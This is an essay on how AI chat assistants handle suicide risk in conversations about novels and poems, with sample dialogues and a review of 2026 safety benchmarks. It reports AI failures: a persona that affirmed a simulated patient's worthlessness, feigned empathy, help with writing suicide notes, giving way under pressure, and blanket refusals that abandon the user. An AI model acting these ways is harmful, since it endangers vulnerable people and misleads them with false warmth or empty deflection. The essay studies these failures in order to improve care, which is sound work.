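> "Yozo's clowning is painfully well observed. At school he falls over on purpose to make everyone laugh, and he's horrified when a boy called Takeichi quietly tells him that he saw through it. Which parts feel like you?"

The word "only" is slightly worrying, but it's too early to draw any conclusions from it. The assistant starts from the text, as shared-reading leaders do, and asks a question that the reader can answer by naming a scene. Whether this works with a chatbot is a matter of judgment.

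> "The clowning, definitely. I'm the funny one at work. I read it on bad nights."

> "How do you usually feel when you put it down on those nights?"

This question is meant to find out whether the book is company or fuel. If the reader says "less lonely", the assistant can carry on talking about Dazai. Suppose the reader says this instead:

> "It used to help. Now it's more like proof that I was right about myself."

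The book now sounds more like fuel, and the reader may be self-triggering. The assistant answers:

> "Yozo is very sure about himself too, but the book ends with a woman who knew him remembering him as a good person. I also want to ask about you. When you read the book as proof, are you having thoughts of suicide?"

The assistant first brings up a part of the novel that the reader has left out, then asks a direct question without hinting at the answer.

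Professionals often ask about suicidal thoughts in a way that invites a "no". *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* analysed 83 occasions when British psychiatrists asked patients about such thoughts. Three-quarters of the questions invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients said no to 66% of these, compared with 43% of the questions that invited a "yes". The evidence is limited, since most of the patients had schizophrenia and only 21 questions invited a "yes", but it's easy to avoid inviting a "no".

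The reader's answer is neither yes nor no:

> "Not exactly. I just get so tired of performing. I'd like it all to stop for a while."

About a quarter of the patients also answered with a story, which usually meant that they had mixed feelings. The psychiatrists tended to press for a yes or no. One patient, in tears, said that she would sometimes like it all to stop. Her psychiatrist kept rephrasing the question, eventually got a "no" about whether she had ever harmed herself, and moved on to other symptoms. An assistant can take up what the person said:

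> "When you say you want it to stop, do you mean the performing, or do you mean that you want to die? It could be some of both."

> "The performing. God, a week of not being funny."

> "That sounds like a reasonable thing to want. Is there anybody you don't have to be funny with?"

The last question points the reader towards other people, which a book can't do and an assistant should. The conversation can then return to Dazai, perhaps to why being seen through frightens Yozo. The assistant shouldn't keep asking about suicide just to be safe, because Bentley and colleagues also give lower scores for repeated safety questions when there is no new sign of risk. It would be a new sign if the reader said next week that the nights were getting worse.

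### From Septimus's death to the reader's own

In Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* (1925), Clarissa Dalloway is giving a party when she hears that a young war veteran, Septimus Smith, has died by suicide. She never met him, but she feels that she understands him. A reader who has been discussing this scene writes:

> "Clarissa gets Septimus better than the people who knew him. I think I'll be next."

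Here is a poor reply at one extreme:

> "I'm not able to discuss this topic. If you are in crisis, please contact a mental health professional. Is there another book I can help you with?"

The reader has just said something frightening, and the assistant offers to talk about a different book. It doesn't ask what the reader meant by "next" or name a particular service.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows why avoiding harmful words isn't enough. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations with people in distress and listed what a good final reply to each should do. Of the 25 models tested, the median model met about 95% of the criteria for avoiding harm, but only 46% of those for calming the situation. The refusal above would probably have the same weakness, but worse.

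At the other extreme, the assistant might write:

> "Clarissa recognises something in Septimus that the others are too ordinary to see. It sounds as if you recognise it too."

This reply is more dangerous because it is attentive and well phrased. The assistant treats Clarissa's feeling as an insight, flatters the reader for sharing it and doesn't ask about suicide.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a Character.AI persona acted as therapist to a simulated patient. It joined in the patient's dark metaphors, stopped offering other perspectives and finally agreed that the patient was worthless. The simulated patient then died by suicide. The case shows how far a chatbot can go along with someone's imagery, though a simulation can't show what would have happened to a real person.

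Warmth alone is a poor sign of safety. In *Deceptive Empathy in Large Language Model Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosures*, Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) found that three models feigned empathy in every response. Another never did, but only because it refused every prompt.

A better reply is short:

> "I'm going to leave the novel for now, because you said you might be next. Are you thinking about suicide?"

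> "yeah. most nights. tonight's worse"

> "I'm glad you told me. Do you have a plan to act on it tonight? You don't need to give me any details."

The second question comes from crisis work. Saltz and Leibowicz give "do you have a plan?" as an example of what people trained in the QPR method ask. The answer shows how urgent the danger is without the assistant needing to know the method. If the reader said they were about to act, the next reply should start with the emergency number and say very little else.

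> "kind of. i haven't decided anything. and don't give me a hotline, i'm not calling one"

Many assistants would go wrong here by politely accepting a refusal of help. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots saved before replying. Sometimes the reasoning mentioned a risk but postponed or skipped a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. An AI judge marked 68% of those replies as failures, compared with 14% when the reasoning mentioned the risk and planned every necessary step. The second group may have included easier cases, and saved reasoning can leave out part of what a model considered, but the failures in the first group still show that recognizing a risk isn't enough.

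The reader has refused one kind of help, so the assistant can accept that and try another:

> "OK, you don't have to call one. If what you've thought of using is near you, can you get away from it, or ask someone to take it? You don't have to tell me what it is. And who could be with you tonight?"

Ursula Whiteside told Frances that one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide is to keep people away from the means they would use. The reply does this without naming a method or asking the reader to describe one.

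> "my brother's ten minutes away. but he's got kids, i can't dump this on him at midnight"

> "You could let him decide that. I'm an AI, so I can't ring him for you, but you could send him this: 'I'm having thoughts of suicide tonight and I don't want to be alone. Can you come over, or ring me now?' You can change anything you like. If he hasn't answered in ten minutes, will you text 988? You wouldn't have to speak to anyone."

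The message uses the word "suicide" because the brother might wait until morning to answer one that only said "I'm having a bad night." Outside the United States and Canada, the assistant would name a local service instead of 988.

In a warm handoff, a clinician puts a patient directly in touch with the next person who will help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They leave open whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff. The closest most assistants can get is probably a message that the reader can send straight away.

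The reply also mentions that the assistant is an AI, to explain why the reader needs somebody else. Whiteside wants chatbots to say that they are machines every time suicide comes up. Clinicians don't seem to agree on this, since those who rated replies for DistressBench often disagreed about whether a reply met the criteria for disclaimers. Mentioning that once, where it is useful, seems enough.

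> "sent it. he's coming"

> "Good. Wait somewhere away from what you'd thought of using. When he gets there, tell him what you told me, even if you feel calmer by then. If you think you're going to act before he arrives, call 911."

The words "even if you feel calmer" matter because people often play down suicidal thoughts in front of someone they love. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal writes that she once hid her own suicidal thoughts, partly so that her parents wouldn't blame themselves. She also expected people to judge her harshly, but they didn't when she finally told them.

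### Writing a safety plan

The brother's visit gets the reader through one night. A safety plan is for the other nights, so the reader should write it when calm. This is how the *Mrs Dalloway* reader might fill one in:

| Part of the plan | What the reader might write |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | I can't sleep, and I start rereading the party scene |
| Things I can do myself | Breathe slowly for five minutes, then put on a comedy |
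| People who help | My brother, and Priya from work, who doesn't ask questions |
| Professionals and crisis services | My doctor in the daytime, 988 by text at night |
| Keeping my distance from danger | My brother is looking after it |

The reader's own details make the plan useful. A plan the assistant wrote alone would contain generic advice that might not help this person at midnight. The assistant should ask for one part at a time, and could start with "What do you notice first, before a night gets bad?" If the reader can't think of anything that helps, the assistant can ask what got them through the last bad night. That may also bring up a reason for living, such as the brother's children. Saltz and Leibowicz say that helping someone identify such reasons can protect them.

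The plan should list rereading one scene from *Mrs Dalloway* at two in the morning as a warning sign, and it might list a comic novel as a way of coping. The reader should ideally go through the finished plan with a doctor or therapist, and the brother should have a copy.

### Going back to the book

While the reader waits for the brother, the assistant can talk about something else if the reader wants to. Whiteside recommends healthy distraction as a way to get through a crisis, and a conversation about a funny book would count. The assistant should leave the scene that led to the disclosure for later.

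Three weeks later, the reader comes back to the same chat:

> "can we do the end of mrs dalloway again? my book group is on thursday"

> "Yes. How have the nights been since your brother came over?"

> "better. i'm seeing someone. still get bad ones but nothing like that"

> "I'm glad. Then I'd start with Septimus. Just before he dies, Woolf tells us he doesn't want to die. Clarissa never finds that out, so she has partly made up the man she admires. Do you think Woolf wants us to notice?"

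The assistant checks on the reader once, in an ordinary way, and then gives a proper literary answer. The point about Septimus is good criticism and corrects the reader's earlier belief that Clarissa understood him best. The book group may disagree, since plenty of people think Clarissa sees something true. The assistant should be willing to argue about it.

The novel's doctors are harder to discuss with this reader. Septimus dies while trying to escape from one of them, and someone who has just started treatment could find that discouraging. The assistant shouldn't pretend the doctors are any good. It can say that Woolf was attacking how doctors treated mental illness in her time, and ask whether the reader's own treatment feels anything like that. If it does, the reader might need a different therapist.

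Some people won't want to open the book again, and that's fine. If the reader had said that the nights were as bad as before, the assistant should have asked about suicide again and discussed Woolf another day. All of this advice is a matter of judgment.

### A farewell poem in the style of Emily Dickinson

Someone who has been chatting about Emily Dickinson's poems asks:

> "Write a farewell poem in her style, from me to my friends. Make it calm so nobody's upset."

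This could be a leaving present from someone who is moving abroad, but the wish that nobody should be upset is worrying. The assistant replies:

> "I won't write that one as it stands, because it could be a goodbye before a suicide. Is that what it's for, or are you moving away?"

Many models would have written the poem. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the person's distress should have been obvious. A model might recommend getting support and supply the note in the same reply, but adding a helpline number doesn't make a note or poem any safer.

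Speaking of Suicide describes a real case that may have been similar. Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter Sophie died by suicide in 2025, says ChatGPT advised Sophie to get professional help and confide in people she loved, but also helped her compose a note.

Suppose the person laughs and says they are moving to Lisbon. The assistant can't be certain this is true, but it can make the poem specific to the move, with packed boxes, the new address and an invitation to visit in spring, so that it would be hard to use as a suicide note.

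Suppose the reply is this instead:

> "it's just a poem. you're the only one i can ask"

Mock and colleagues found that this kind of pressure often works. When simulated teenagers pushed back after a chatbot had refused something, failures became more common on several limits. Chatbots with no special instructions for teenagers were about 12 percentage points more likely to give a mental health diagnosis or help with substance misuse. The researchers don't give a figure for farewell poems, but the risk seems similar. The assistant should stick to its refusal without becoming colder:

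> "I'd enjoy writing almost anything else in her style, but I won't write this. I also don't want to be the only one you can ask. Are you thinking about suicide?"

> "maybe. i just don't want them to feel bad"

> "You obviously care about them. Which of them would you most want with you tonight? I can help you write to that person now to ask them to come over or ring you."

The assistant uses the person's concern for their friends as a reason to contact one of them. It doesn't say how devastated the friends would be. That might be true, but someone who already feels like a burden could hear it as blame, and Bentley and colleagues count blaming or shaming a person as potentially very harmful. The person still gets help with a piece of writing, but it is now a request for company. Next, the assistant should ask about a plan for tonight, as it did with the *Mrs Dalloway* reader.

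### Could existing tests judge these conversations?

Developers can't have clinicians read every conversation, so they increasingly use one AI model to play the person in distress and another to judge the replies. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, present a newer version of the criteria that Bentley and colleagues tested. It has 100 invented users, ten of whom are not at risk, and it judges safety without measuring whether a conversation does any good. Three recent tests cover different parts of the conversations above:

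| Test | How the conversations work | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | A simulated user answers freely for up to 30 turns | Noticing risk, asking about it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive and keeping to an AI's limits |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians write the person's messages in advance, usually three of them | A separate list of criteria for each conversation, applied to the last reply |
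| Mock and colleagues | A simulated teenager follows a clinician's outline for up to 20 exchanges | 22 criteria, including indirect signs of suicide risk and emotional dependence on the chatbot |

In DistressBench, the clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and a reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose the criteria for the *Mrs Dalloway* reader were asking about suicide (20), naming a crisis service (12) and using a calm tone (8). A reply that asked about suicide in a calm tone but didn't name a crisis service would score 28 out of 40, or 70%. Across the whole test, the median model scored about 71% and the best 88%.

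Some of these scoring rules would treat the *Mrs Dalloway* conversation unfairly. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so the assistant would get no credit for suggesting one message earlier that the reader text 988. Longer replies also tended to score higher on DistressBench, and the top model wrote a median of 747 words, which someone in crisis at midnight may not read. VERA-MH, by contrast, treats giving resources in an overwhelming way as a fault.

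When a model met every DistressBench criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed something the clinicians wanted it to do to connect the person with help in 35% of conversations. Most of these replies offered some route to help, but it was often incomplete or generic. The models could usually pick out a better reply when the researchers showed them the criterion, yet they tended to prefer their own. Developers may therefore need to change what models consider a good reply, as well as teach them to spot danger.

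Chatbots still handle indirect remarks poorly. In SAFE-Teen, they failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 52% of scenarios, even with instructions written for teenage users. The failure rate for individual conversations was lower, because a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed any version of it. The same instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, so instructions can change some behaviors more easily than others.

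A developer would also want to know exactly when an assistant failed to notice that the conversation had shifted from Septimus to the reader. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses an AI judge to rate the danger in each of the person's messages and whether the chatbot recognised it in its next reply. That would suit these conversations well, but such ratings need checking. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label conversations turn by turn, the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers dropped the measure.

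The three tests in the table judge each conversation separately, so none of them would pick up the conversation three weeks later. They also don't measure whether the assistant understood Dazai. But a developer could borrow a method from SAFE-Teen, which pauses a conversation at an important point, copies it and continues each copy with a different answer from the teenager. A developer could pause the *No Longer Human* conversation after "How do you usually feel when you put it down?" and have one reader say "less lonely", another say "like I was right about myself" and a third change the subject. A good assistant would keep talking about the novel with the first, ask the second about suicide, and stay alert while letting the third change the subject.
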